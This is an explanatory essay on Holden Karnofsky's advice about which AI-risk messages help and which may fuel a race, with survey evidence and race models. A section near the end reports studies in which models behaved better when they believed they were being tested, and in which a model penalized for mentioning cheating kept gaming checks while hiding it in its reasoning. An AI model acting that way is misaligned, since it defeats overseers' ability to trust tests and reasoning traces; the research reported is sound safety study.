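# Holden Karnofsky on which messages about AI risk help and which may fuel a race

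## What did Karnofsky advise people to say about AI?

In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large philanthropic funder, published *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* on his blog Cold Takes. The essay is for people who want to talk to others about the risks of artificial intelligence, and it advises them to be careful about telling people how powerful AI will be. Listeners who learn that AI will soon matter enormously, or that it is dangerous in some unspecified way, may conclude that they should build it first. Karnofsky preferred messages that explain why powerful AI could harm the people who make it, and why developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it.

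Karnofsky came to the subject through charity. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for evidence-backed charities in global health and development, and then Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that takes bigger risks. In 2021 Open Philanthropy split its leadership between two chief executives. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he kept the work aimed at the very long-run future, including grants on pandemics and on risks from advanced AI. In February 2023 he disclosed in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* that his wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at the AI company Anthropic, had earlier worked at OpenAI, and owned equity in both.

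### The "most important century"

The phrase in the essay's title comes from a series of posts Karnofsky wrote in 2021. His summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, argues that technology could eventually produce a civilization spread across the galaxy, that AI could bring this about much sooner than most people imagine, and that AI capable of this will probably arrive this century. He conceded that the thesis has "a wacky, sci-fi feel."

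Karnofsky argued from economic history that for most of the past, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which yielded more resources. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth leveled off and extra wealth made people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do everything humans do to advance science would restore the loop, because extra resources would again produce more minds. He called such AI PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement.

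PASTA is his leading example of transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He estimated in *Call to Vigilance*, the last post of the series, published in 2021, that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

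Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not want. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky traced this possibility to how developers train modern systems. They reward good results over an enormous amount of trial and error, which produces a vast set of numbers that nobody can simply read to find the system's goals. If a system is rewarded for advancing science, and its successes tend to give it control of more electricity, it might learn to pursue electricity directly, and its makers might not notice until the system had become quite powerful. Karnofsky compared this with human evolution, in which natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet many people care more about status or enjoyment.

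### Caution and competition

In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, another post from the 2021 series, Karnofsky described two ways to think about how people should respond to this. His later advice on messages depends on the contrast between them.

In the caution frame, the main danger is building powerful AI too fast or too carelessly, so that everyone loses. Karnofsky thought the worst outcome was misaligned AI taking control of the future, and the next worst was a scramble among countries or coalitions with advanced technology trying to outgrow or attack one another. He hoped for negotiated rules or, best of all, enough coordination to put off irreversible steps while people work out what future they want. People who hold this view favor building trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, an international conference meant to reduce the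 risk of military conflict. They also want to discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI research, and to have labs think through the implications of their work before publishing it or scaling it up.

People who take the competition frame care most about which country, company or people build powerful AI first, since the builders could end up making the crucial decisions for everyone else. They may push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up labs whose leaders seem likely to decide wisely.

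Speed and an adversarial foreign policy are often goals in the competition frame, but they are among the main things to avoid in the caution frame. Karnofsky noted that this division is a simplification. Someone worried mainly about misaligned AI might still want one country to hurry now, to gain a lead long enough to slow down later.

Karnofsky took both frames seriously but was unsure which mattered more, or whether either was much help. The answer depended largely on the difficulty of alignment, the technical problem of building AI that does not end up with dangerous aims of its own. If alignment is easy, whoever builds powerful AI first will probably be able to use it, so it makes sense to ask who that will be. If it is very hard, a developer that rushes to be first may be harmed along with everyone else. Specialists disagreed widely about the risk. In an informal survey Karnofsky cited,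 which was sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%.

Karnofsky worried that people would lean toward competition for poor reasons. He thought that helping the good guys win is more stirring than avoiding a shared accident, and that people tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. He also thought that work that speeds up a favored company or country can be lucrative and exciting, and that falling behind a rival is easier to fear than misaligned AI, which sounds like *The Terminator*. He offered no data for these expectations about human nature.

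By January 2023 he mostly emphasized caution. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, published a few weeks before the essay on messages, he still called it enormously important who leads on transformative AI. But he gave priority to the risk of misaligned AI, partly because he thought people underrated it. He also saw no good test for picking a leader, since he had watched rival developers each claim to be helping the world by getting there before the other. He tentatively suggested putting more trust in those willing to hurt their own chances of leading in order to lower everyone's risk.

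### What to say, and what not to say on its own

Karnofsky thought that practically anyone could help spread the right ideas, if only by talking to friends. He wrote mainly for people who are good at reaching some audience, even a small one, such as journalists, novelists, TV writers, TikTokers, and people with unusual professional networks. He believed that very few people understood the important ideas about AI, and that many found the subject too "weird" to bring up. Hearing others discuss it sensibly might make it feel acceptable.

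Karnofsky wanted listeners to understand AI risk well enough to argue about it in detail. He thought that shouting slogans, such as that AI is the biggest deal ever or that AI development should be illegal, could do more harm than good, if only by making the ideas annoying. He also wasn't satisfied with statements so broad that nobody would object, such as "AI systems could harm society."

Karnofsky worried about two kinds of message when spread "in isolation," meaning without a serious effort to add the others he recommended. The first is that powerful AI is important and may come soon. He illustrated the risk with a friend who hears this and rushes off to help build it. The second is that AI is dangerous, without explaining how or mentioning only the dangers that are easy to understand. This can prompt the same reaction, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful." It also leaves people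 with a poor understanding of the problem. If the one danger they know about turns out milder than they feared, they may decide that the whole risk has passed and call for AI to be developed as fast as possible.

Karnofsky believed both of these messages himself but objected to stopping there. In the February 2023 post for AI companies, he rejected the view that it was too late to hold back excitement about AI, since investment still had plenty of room to grow. A few months later, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he granted that one more person hyping AI now made much less difference. He still advised people against hyping AI to listeners over whom they had unusual influence, because plenty of people had not yet gone into AI.

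He recommended six messages:

- Misaligned AI could come into conflict with all humans, its own makers included (the danger-to-makers message).
- AI systems could behave deceptively, so apparent evidence of safety may mislead.
- AI projects should demonstrate that powerful systems are safe before deploying them (the show-safety-first message).
- Alignment research is good for society.
- Companies and other institutions may need to act in unusual ways.
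- We are not ready for this.

### Research, unusual companies and a lack of readiness

Karnofsky's message about alignment research was that it deserves prestige. Most of his readers could not become leading researchers, but they could add to a general sense that those who can do this work should. He thought people admired science too indiscriminately. In his view, science had been good for humanity so far, but growing technological power was also raising the odds of a catastrophe that wipes out the gains, particularly through AI or biological weapons. He wanted people to distinguish especially dangerous research from especially beneficial research, and he considered alignment research clearly beneficial.

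Here too, he hoped people would go beyond general praise and explain particular lines of research, how each might help or fail, and what makes it interesting as science. He had tried this in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, using an analogy from his colleague Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a giant company and must hire an adult to run it. The child might limit what the adult may do or know, or have the candidates assess one another and then check only simple facts. Researchers could likewise build AI systems with limited aims, or set some systems to supervise others.

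Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Karnofsky again after Karnofsky had joined Anthropic. Karnofsky said that safety work no longer needed people who could invent their own theoretical projects, and that there was now probably a way to use almost any skill. Listeners persuaded by the message can therefore act on it more easily than in 2023, when they might have found little to do.

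Karnofsky wrote that companies might have to act in unusual ways, by which he meant against their commercial interest. He wrote that it made him sweat to meet people at AI companies who seemed to treat making money and benefiting humanity as roughly the same goal. An ordinary corporation has legal duties to its shareholders, who could sue it for holding back a profitable system even if that system put the whole world at risk. He wanted AI companies to adopt structures that would let them hold back such a system, such as the public benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh interests besides the shareholders'. He did not think avoiding misaligned AI should be a company's only aim, and he expected even careful companies to have to balance caution against competition.

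In the February post, Karnofsky advised companies to decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, whom they would notify about a dangerous one, and how they would prepare employees and investors for decisions that cost money. He favored public commitments about such cases but thought they should generally be non-binding, because nobody can foresee the circumstances well enough. He wrote that when a company presented a decision as good for humanity, he often asked himself whether the wish for commercial success alone could justify it. For instance, training a chatbot not to produce toxic language helps to sell it but may do little about the risks that worried him most.

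"We're not ready for this" covers more than misaligned AI. A country that gets powerful AI a few months before others might end up with technology effectively centuries ahead of theirs. Digital minds that can copy themselves would raise questions that existing law cannot handle, such as whether each copy gets a vote. Karnofsky had few answers to these problems, and said he would by default want to slow everything down if that were possible. Failing that, he hoped for a change of mood. He thought people should respond to the most important century with something closer to nausea, and then sit down to think, rather than say "Woohoo, let's GO for it!" as if they thought they had found a billion-dollar company.

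To get this across, he suggested describing, as realistically and in as much detail as possible, what the world might look like after AI had sped up science enormously. The strangeness of that world might make people less eager to rush. But the description would also show how powerful AI could be, which is the message he least wanted people to hear on its own. He said he was not at all sure about the idea.

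### How to say it

Karnofsky gave only broad guidelines on how to communicate about AI and left the rest to people who know their audiences. He preferred sustained, repeated contact with friends or regular readers to viral posts, except for people skilled enough to convey subtle ideas in a viral post. He thought success should be judged by whether people really understand the main points, not by whether they click "like" on something loosely related.

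He also urged people to be concrete, because readers had consistently told him that this helped in his own writing. Real cases and simple analogies are easy to remember, but a badly chosen one can leave out the feature it is meant to explain. In the 80,000 Hours interview he called himself "very mediocre with metaphors," and Wiblin offered one from the researcher Katja Grace. She compares AI developers to people standing together on a frozen lake, rather than runners in a race. The ice is so thin that if any of them starts to run, all of them fall through. The analogy suits Karnofsky's purpose because it shows that even the fastest developer would lose.

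In a footnote, Karnofsky addressed the objection that his own series had told the world AI could be a huge deal, and soon. He replied that people need to understand this before they can do useful work on the problem, and that he had wanted to make the claim more credible and hear criticism of it. But he had been nervous about the effect and had taken precautions. He chose a title about a century because he expected a time frame to excite the people he hoped to reach more than the people he worried about. He raised misaligned AI in two pieces before discussing how soon transformative AI might come, and he wrote at length about the danger of overrating competition. He closed the series with *Call to Vigilance*, in which he asked readers not to rush to act.

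Karnofsky did not claim to have struck the right balance, and he gave no evidence of how readers had reacted. He had also limited his publicity, accepting podcast invitations but not seeking them, because he thought people who came to him would treat the subject more carefully.

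## Why might a warning about powerful AI make people race?

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky used a short story to show how a warning about AI could backfire. Someone wants a friend to care about the risks of AI, and plans to say that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without first believing that AI could be so powerful, so the person starts with that point. But it is also the easier point to understand, and the only one the friend takes in. The friend decides that people or countries they like should build powerful AI first, and goes off to help.

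The argument behind the story, which can be called the backfire argument, has four premises:

1. People must accept that AI could be very powerful before they will care that it is dangerous.
2. AI's power is easier to understand than its danger.
3. People who accept only that AI is powerful tend to adopt the competition frame, in which what matters most is who builds it first.
4. Racing, which means speeding up AI development to get ahead of rivals, makes a bad outcome more likely.

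In the 2023 essay, Karnofsky wrote that the friend picks the competition frame because it is easier to understand. In his 2021 Cold Takes post on the two frames, he gave reasons that had more to do with motivation, such as the thrill of beating the bad guys and the money to be made along the way. A better explanation can clear up a misunderstanding but may do little to make a lucrative job less attractive.

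Karnofsky worried most about people in and around governments, especially in national security. He saw government culture as "particularly obsessed with staying ahead of other countries" and much less interested in dangers shared by the whole world, such as pandemics. An official with this outlook who hears that AI is dangerous may conclude that their country has to build it first. Karnofsky recommended two pieces, *Killer Apps* and *Technology Roulette*, that try to persuade policymakers that being ahead is not the same as being secure.

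He wrote that he had seen something like the friend's story happen in "multiple significant instances," but that he shouldn't give specific examples. His work brought him into contact with people at AI companies, so his account is some evidence that this happens. But without names or details, nobody else can check whether those people had missed the danger, or whether they would have joined the race anyway.

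### When does a half-understood message do more harm than good?

A simple calculation, offered here as an illustration and not taken from Karnofsky, shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that everyone who hears a message comes to believe that AI will be powerful, and that a share *p* of them also accept that it is dangerous. Each person who accepts both points does an amount of good *c*, perhaps by supporting safety rules. Each of the others does an amount of harm *r* by helping to race. The message does more good than harm if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*r*, which means:

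*p* > *r* / (*c* + *r*)

If a racer does twice as much harm as a careful person does good (*r* = 2*c*), more than two-thirds of listeners must accept both points for the talk to do net good. If a racer does only a quarter as much harm (*r* = *c*/4), more than one-fifth is enough. With an audience of 100 people, half of whom accept both points, the talk does net harm of 50*c* in the first case and net good of 37.5*c* in the second.

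Communicators can therefore explain more fully, so that more people accept both points, or choose messages that do less harm when people only half understand them. Karnofsky recommended both. His message that AI could harm the people who build it is an example of the second approach, since someone who remembers only that danger has less reason to hurry.

The calculation wrongly treats all listeners as equally influential. If one of them goes on to found an AI company, that person's reaction may matter more than everyone else's combined. Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy alongside Karnofsky, described an extreme case in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who think about humanity's vast future decides to end it, and that ending it is 1,000 times easier than protecting it. Drawing attention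 to the risks could then be very dangerous, even though nearly everyone who listens means well. In the terms of the calculation, *r* is 1,000 times *c*, so a message that 99.9% of people take in the right way does about as much harm as good.

### What do surveys suggest?

Karnofsky did not estimate how many people misunderstand warnings about AI or what they do next. Surveys of the public offer some indirect evidence.

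Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. They asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent put the chance of such machines by 2028 at 54%. About 34% expected the machines to be bad for humanity in the long run, about 27% expected them to be good, and 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction." People who expected worse outcomes tended to be less supportive of developing the technology (the correlation was 0.69).

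Many Americans were therefore willing to say, when asked, that very powerful AI might arrive soon and might do great harm. This counts against the idea that the public finds AI's danger much harder to accept than its power. But expecting harm is easier than understanding how AI might come to have dangerous goals, and Karnofsky thought people lacked that understanding.

Zhang and Dafoe also ran an experiment on messages about an AI arms race between the United States and China. All the respondents read that the two countries were investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons, surveillance and other uses. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The rest, in three groups of about 500, each read one further message:

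- The nationalist message argued that the US should invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior US security official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.
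- The common-humanity message gave the same warning about accidents but quoted Stephen Hawking, who thought AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or, with proper management, a force for good.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

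The war-risk message reduced support for military investment, the opposite of what we would expect if warnings about AI generally made people want to race. This was the only clear effect in the experiment. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27% but did not state the unit. It cannot be 27 percentage points, because the share of people who agreed fell only from 49% in the control group to 46%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. On a scale from −2 to 2, leaving out people who answered "I don't know," the average answer fell from about 0.62 to about 0.43. Zhang and Dafoe called the decrease slight.

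The nationalist message did not make people more eager to compete either, since 48% of those who read it supported more military investment. The common-humanity message made no clear difference, although it differed from the war-risk message only in its closing quotation. The war-risk message's effect, the only one found, may therefore have depended on Musk's words or been partly due to chance.

Respondents' support for more military investment was almost uncorrelated with their support for cooperation with China (−0.05), so most did not seem to divide into a cautious camp and a competitive one.

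The experiment only partly tests the backfire argument. Even the control group had read about an arms race, so the results cannot show how people react when they first hear that AI is powerful. Zhang and Dafoe also surveyed ordinary adults just after they had read a few sentences, whereas Karnofsky worried most about officials and others who could act on what they heard.

A more recent survey fits the backfire argument better. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyzes a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated four risks of AI: mass unemployment, a loss of control over people's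 lives, the manipulation of voters, and threats to humanity's existence.

The researchers expected people who saw more risk to be less supportive of military AI, but found the opposite. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12), after they accounted for perceived benefits, attitudes to military force and several other factors. A person at the top of the risk scale would be only about 0.6 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. Perceived benefits were more strongly linked to support, with each extra point going with 0.45 points more support.

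Jungherr and colleagues offered two explanations. Some people may worry about AI because they think it is powerful, expect other states to build military versions, and conclude that their own country needs them too. Karnofsky's friend reasoned similarly. Alternatively, people who give AI a high risk rating may think that it matters a lot, for good and ill.

The survey cannot show which explanation is right, but another of its results is some evidence against the first. People with more confidence in international rules and institutions were more supportive of military AI. If people supported it because they felt a dangerous world left no choice, support should have been strongest among those who thought these institutions were failing. Some respondents may also give high ratings to most things, which would make unrelated opinions appear correlated.

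A correlation at one point in time does not show that a warning changed anyone's mind. People can approve of military uses of AI without wanting their country to develop it faster. The risk score also combines lost jobs with human extinction, so it cannot show how people respond to the particular fear that AI might turn on its makers.

### Did early warnings help to create DeepMind and OpenAI?

Critics of AI safety campaigning argue that early warnings about AI helped create DeepMind, now part of Google, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

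Karnofsky's colleague Berger raised this possibility in the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. He cited a tweet by his friend Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, about the effects of concern over AI among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects had been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI progress overall. Berger said that Nielsen was not necessarily right, and that the outcome was not clearly bad even if he was. But Berger thought it showed how well-meaning people could do harm by drawing attention to a risk, and he had not seen effective altruists grapple with it much.

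*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) in Palladium magazine, describes ties between the AI risk movement and the companies DeepMind and OpenAI. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the Singularity Institute, the AI risk nonprofit of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to Yudkowsky's movement, also invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, which was set up to popularize such concerns. Months later, both helped found OpenAI.

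Landau-Taylor also wrote that the danger was obvious in advance. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement why they expected their awareness campaign to help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research the leaders feared. By his account, both agreed that this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would be greater. He admitted that the critics had wrongly imagined a contest between nations, like the space race, rather than one between American companies seeking profit.

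People who worried about AI brought money and attention to both companies. It is less clear that they sped up AI overall, because that depends on what the founders and investors would have done otherwise and how soon other companies would have made the same advances. Tallinn has said that he reached out to companies already building AI, including DeepMind, because he thought they should be aware of the safety argument.

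OpenAI also doesn't quite fit the story of the friend, who never took in the danger. Musk and Sutskever signed a letter about safety before they helped start the company, so at least some people seem to accept the danger and build anyway.

Landau-Taylor expected governments to repeat the pattern. He argued that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future, it will take over the research and push it forward for military purposes, as he believed it had done with every powerful new technology of the past century. Karnofsky has the same worry about security officials but states it with much less confidence. But governments can fund and restrict a technology at the same time, so military interest alone would not show that the warnings had failed.

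In a footnote to the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky acknowledged that someone could argue that efforts to raise awareness had so far done more harm than good by attracting investment to AI, but he disagreed. He imagined that without those efforts, the world would have almost no awareness of the major risks and almost no community working on them. It might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but he thought it would be worse off on balance. He was not a neutral judge of this history, since Open Philanthropy had directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and he had taken a seat on OpenAI's board.

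His reply depends on how much a community of worried people can achieve compared with what the world could have done with the lost time, and he did not try to estimate either. He also compared all the warnings ever given with none. Even if the warnings were worthwhile overall, the next one might not be, particularly if a community already exists and the new warning mainly attracts people who want to build AI.

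Peter Slattery, however, argued in a comment that posts about AI safety no longer reveal that AI is powerful, because people have been able to see it for themselves since ChatGPT. If so, warnings do less harm than they used to, since fewer people learn about AI's power from them. This is a good reason to worry less about messages to the general public. It is less reassuring about officials and investors, who may know that chatbots are useful but could still learn from a warning that AI could transform the economy or decide a war.

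### Is racing harmful?

In his 2021 Cold Takes post, Karnofsky saw a case for racing, since an authoritarian government that built powerful AI first might use it to entrench its power permanently. He could imagine a government that treats AI as a competition, builds powerful AI long before anyone else, and then makes good decisions that prevent a wider conflict. But he could not name a government that he felt great about trusting to do this.

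Landau-Taylor disagreed that going slower would help. He thought American institutions were becoming less competent, so a delay of five or ten years could leave a worse government in charge when the critical moment came. He saw no good reason to expect human-level AI soon, but wrote that if he did, he would want it to come sooner. He also complained that advocates of delay could not explain why it would lead to more care. But Karnofsky had suggested in 2021 that a delay would give researchers more time to work on preventing misaligned AI and give countries more time to build trust. Alignment research, at least, could advance even while governments got worse.

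In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that powerful countries would not serve even their own interests by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They thought that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability, and make technical safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubted that the winner could dominate the losers completely, so they thought the prize was smaller than supporters of racing believe. In their view, international cooperation, perhaps along with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

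Supporters of racing also tend to underestimate how rivals will respond. Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that if OpenAI's research was relevant to building superintelligence, OpenAI's existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. Sharing its results openly would also help developers who cared less about safety. A company or country that joins the race to be the careful one can therefore make everyone else less careful. Karnofsky also warned in 2021 that countries that suspect one another of seeking permanent control might attack early to prevent it.

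The disagreement is largely about whether rivals would slow down too. An agreement could make both sides safer if a rival is racing mainly out of fear. But if the rival would carry on in secret, a country that slows down may give up its lead for little gain in safety. Cooperation is more attractive if countries can detect cheating. Karnofsky suggested in the 2023 essay that governments could watch for projects that use huge amounts of computing power, much as the United States already looks for signs that other states are developing nuclear weapons.

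## Do the messages he preferred avoid the problem?

Karnofsky's main way around the backfire argument was to warn that misaligned AI could harm whoever builds it. A government that learns only that AI could be a powerful weapon has a reason to get it first. If it also believes this warning, it no longer sees winning the race as protection. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expected people who understood this risk to see "a case for moving slowly and working together."

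The message distinguishes AI from other weapons. A state with a nuclear bomb still decides whether to use it, so having more bombs than a rival can seem safer than having fewer. A misaligned AI system could act without its owner's permission, and a more capable system would be harder to stop. Being ahead of other countries would not protect a state from its own system.

Films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* have made the idea familiar, but Karnofsky thought this might do more harm than good, because people tend to dismiss anything that sounds like science fiction. He wanted communicators to explain how training could give a system dangerous goals. Otherwise, he thought, the worry sounds like "lazy anthropomorphism," as if people were imagining that computers think like humans.

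### Evidence of safety can mislead

Karnofsky also feared that people would take the danger seriously for a while and then decide too early that it had passed. He imagined that after some alarming incidents, developers would train AI systems to behave better. The incidents would become rarer, and people would conclude that researchers had solved the problem. But the systems would have learned to misbehave only when nobody would notice, or when they were powerful enough that being caught no longer mattered.

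He used two analogies to explain why tests might miss this. The cyclist Lance Armstrong looked unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he was so good at hiding it, and an AI system might likewise pass its tests by hiding bad behavior. While King Lear ruled, he could not tell from his daughters' behavior how they would treat him after he gave his power away. Similarly, people cannot safely find out how an AI system would behave if it were in charge.

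In another post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky granted that AI companies need some degree of safety to sell their products and that they respond when early problems appear. He worried that this would not be enough, because safety is hard to measure and companies have strong incentives to release systems quickly.

In 2023 he wrote that AI systems did not really deceive people in this way. Some papers had described something similar, but he thought it was far from what worried him most. By 2025, researchers could produce parts of his sequence in experiments.

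OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported one such result in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that the models behaved better when they believed this. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside the tests.

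Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found a more direct example in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for instance by making the automatic checks pass without solving the problem. When they penalized it for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

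The experiments showed that training can remove the signs of bad behavior without removing all of the behavior, which makes Karnofsky's message easier to explain with real cases. Neither experiment showed a model hiding a long-term plan to take power.

The message complicates his demand that developers show a system is safe before they release it. If a system's good behavior might be an act, a company could complain that no test result would satisfy its critics. Karnofsky accepted that people would have to use judgment, but he thought it would help if companies agreed in advance that certain kinds of evidence were not good enough.

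### Accepting the danger and racing anyway

Someone can believe everything in these two messages and still want to race. They may think a reckless rival will build powerful AI whatever they do, so holding back would only leave them exposed to the rival's mistakes. Or, as Karnofsky had conceded in 2021, they may want a lead so that they can slow down later.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made both arguments in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence.

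Aschenbrenner understood the danger. In the chapter *Superalignment*, he wrote that nobody yet knew how to control such systems reliably and that failure could easily be catastrophic. He thought AI systems might learn to behave well only while people were watching. He also imagined very nearly the sequence Karnofsky had described, in which developers catch a system misbehaving in a test, adjust their procedure until the problem goes away, and tell themselves that they will probably be fine, while China, which has just stolen their model, is close behind.

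In *The Free World Must Prevail*, however, Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States had to win. He argued that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence (AI far smarter than any human) would give a country complete military dominance, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. He thought China could catch up by stealing American research and building power plants faster than the United States. He also shared Karnofsky's fear of permanent authoritarian rule.

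He dismissed an international treaty on safety as "fanciful" because any government that took AI seriously enough to worry about its dangers would also realize how much it could gain by breaking the agreement, and a few months of secret work might be enough to win. He thought the best hope was for democracies to have a large lead. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical point or move much of its computing power to alignment research, while a two-month lead would leave no time to spare for safety. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States could offer to share the benefits of AI and leave China alone if it accepted safety rules.

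Like some of OpenAI's founders, Aschenbrenner wanted to build powerful AI despite the danger, but he thought the danger was smaller than Karnofsky feared. He called misaligned superintelligence "probably not the biggest AI risk" and was optimistic that researchers could solve the technical problem. In *Parting Thoughts*, he listed "America must lead" as a principle alongside "We need to not screw it up." To change his mind, someone would have to convince him that misaligned AI was a bigger threat than a Chinese victory, or that a lead would not provide the safety he expected.

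Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a simple example in *The Manhattan Trap* of how a government might weigh these threats. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. If the United States regards those outcomes as equally bad, it will build, even though it accepts that AI could destroy its makers, because 10% is less than 20%. A warning would change the decision only if it convinced the government that the risk of losing control was above 20%, or that human extinction would be much worse than defeat.

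Katzke and Futerman thought such a calculation left out too much, and their objection is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. If China believes the United States is about to gain permanent dominance, it has a reason to attack American data centers before the work is finished. China might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would lack the large lead that was supposed to make it safe. They also argued that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved extremely fast, which is when researchers would have the least time to learn to control it.

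Aschenbrenner foresaw that a losing country might try sabotage, which was one of his reasons for offering China a deal. But he wanted to delay the offer until it was clear that the United States would win, and China would have strong reasons to attempt sabotage before then.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it can expect 10*q* points from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from racing, so holding back is better if *q* is more than one-ninth. The numbers are invented, so one-ninth is not an estimate of how much trust governments need. But the example shows why the message that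 AI endangers its makers may not be enough on its own, since two countries that fear AI will still race if each is sure that the other will.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) studied how much governments would have to fear a catastrophe to pause instead of race. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. In their model, each country can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both sides. Whether the countries race depends on how bad each thinks the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely, how far apart they are in the race, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how certain they are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

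If both countries think the catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it less, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other to keep to it. If they fear it even less, both race, even if they recognize that racing will probably end badly. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level. The leader may also pause while the country behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps going.

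Karnofsky's message could therefore stop a race in principle, but an only moderately worried government may behave just like one that is not worried at all. The model does not measure how worried real governments are. Roussel and colleagues pointed to open letters and opinion polls as signs that concern is rising, but a government may still fear a rival more than it fears AI, even if its public wants caution.

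Deogin (2024) argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* made the dangerous world it described more likely by presenting superintelligence as a matter of national security. This is close to Karnofsky's worry about officials, except that Aschenbrenner's message included a long account of how AI might escape control.

### How much detail do people need?

When Karnofsky shared the Cold Takes essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers questioned how he wanted people to explain the danger.

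Arden Koehler agreed that explaining how AI might develop dangerous goals would help people avoid thinking of it as a human mind. But she warned communicators to present any mechanism as just one example. Otherwise people might think that fixing that mechanism would solve the whole problem, or reject the whole argument if the description turned out to be wrong. Karnofsky replied, "Agreed!" His own advice to be concrete carries this risk, since people are most likely to remember the vivid example in an explanation.

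Lizka Vaintrob, who chose the essay for the forum's list of recommended posts, thought Karnofsky was too hard on simple messages. She wrote that indiscriminate dumbing down was risky, but that shortening a technical argument and focusing on its main points could be very useful. A demonstration of a new AI system can impress anyone, whereas the reasons to worry are often buried in difficult texts. People who cannot follow those texts may appeal to experts or explain the argument badly. The thread contains no reply from Karnofsky, but their views are compatible, because he objected to messages that leave out the important and unintuitive parts, and a good short explanation can keep them.

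A commenter called freedomandutility agreed that the two claims in Karnofsky's story might backfire on their own. They proposed warning only against building AI "too quickly," not "incautiously," and adding that society should put more money into AI safety research before anyone builds powerful AI. They thought any further detail would do net harm by slowing the spread of the message. Karnofsky does not appear to have answered this either.

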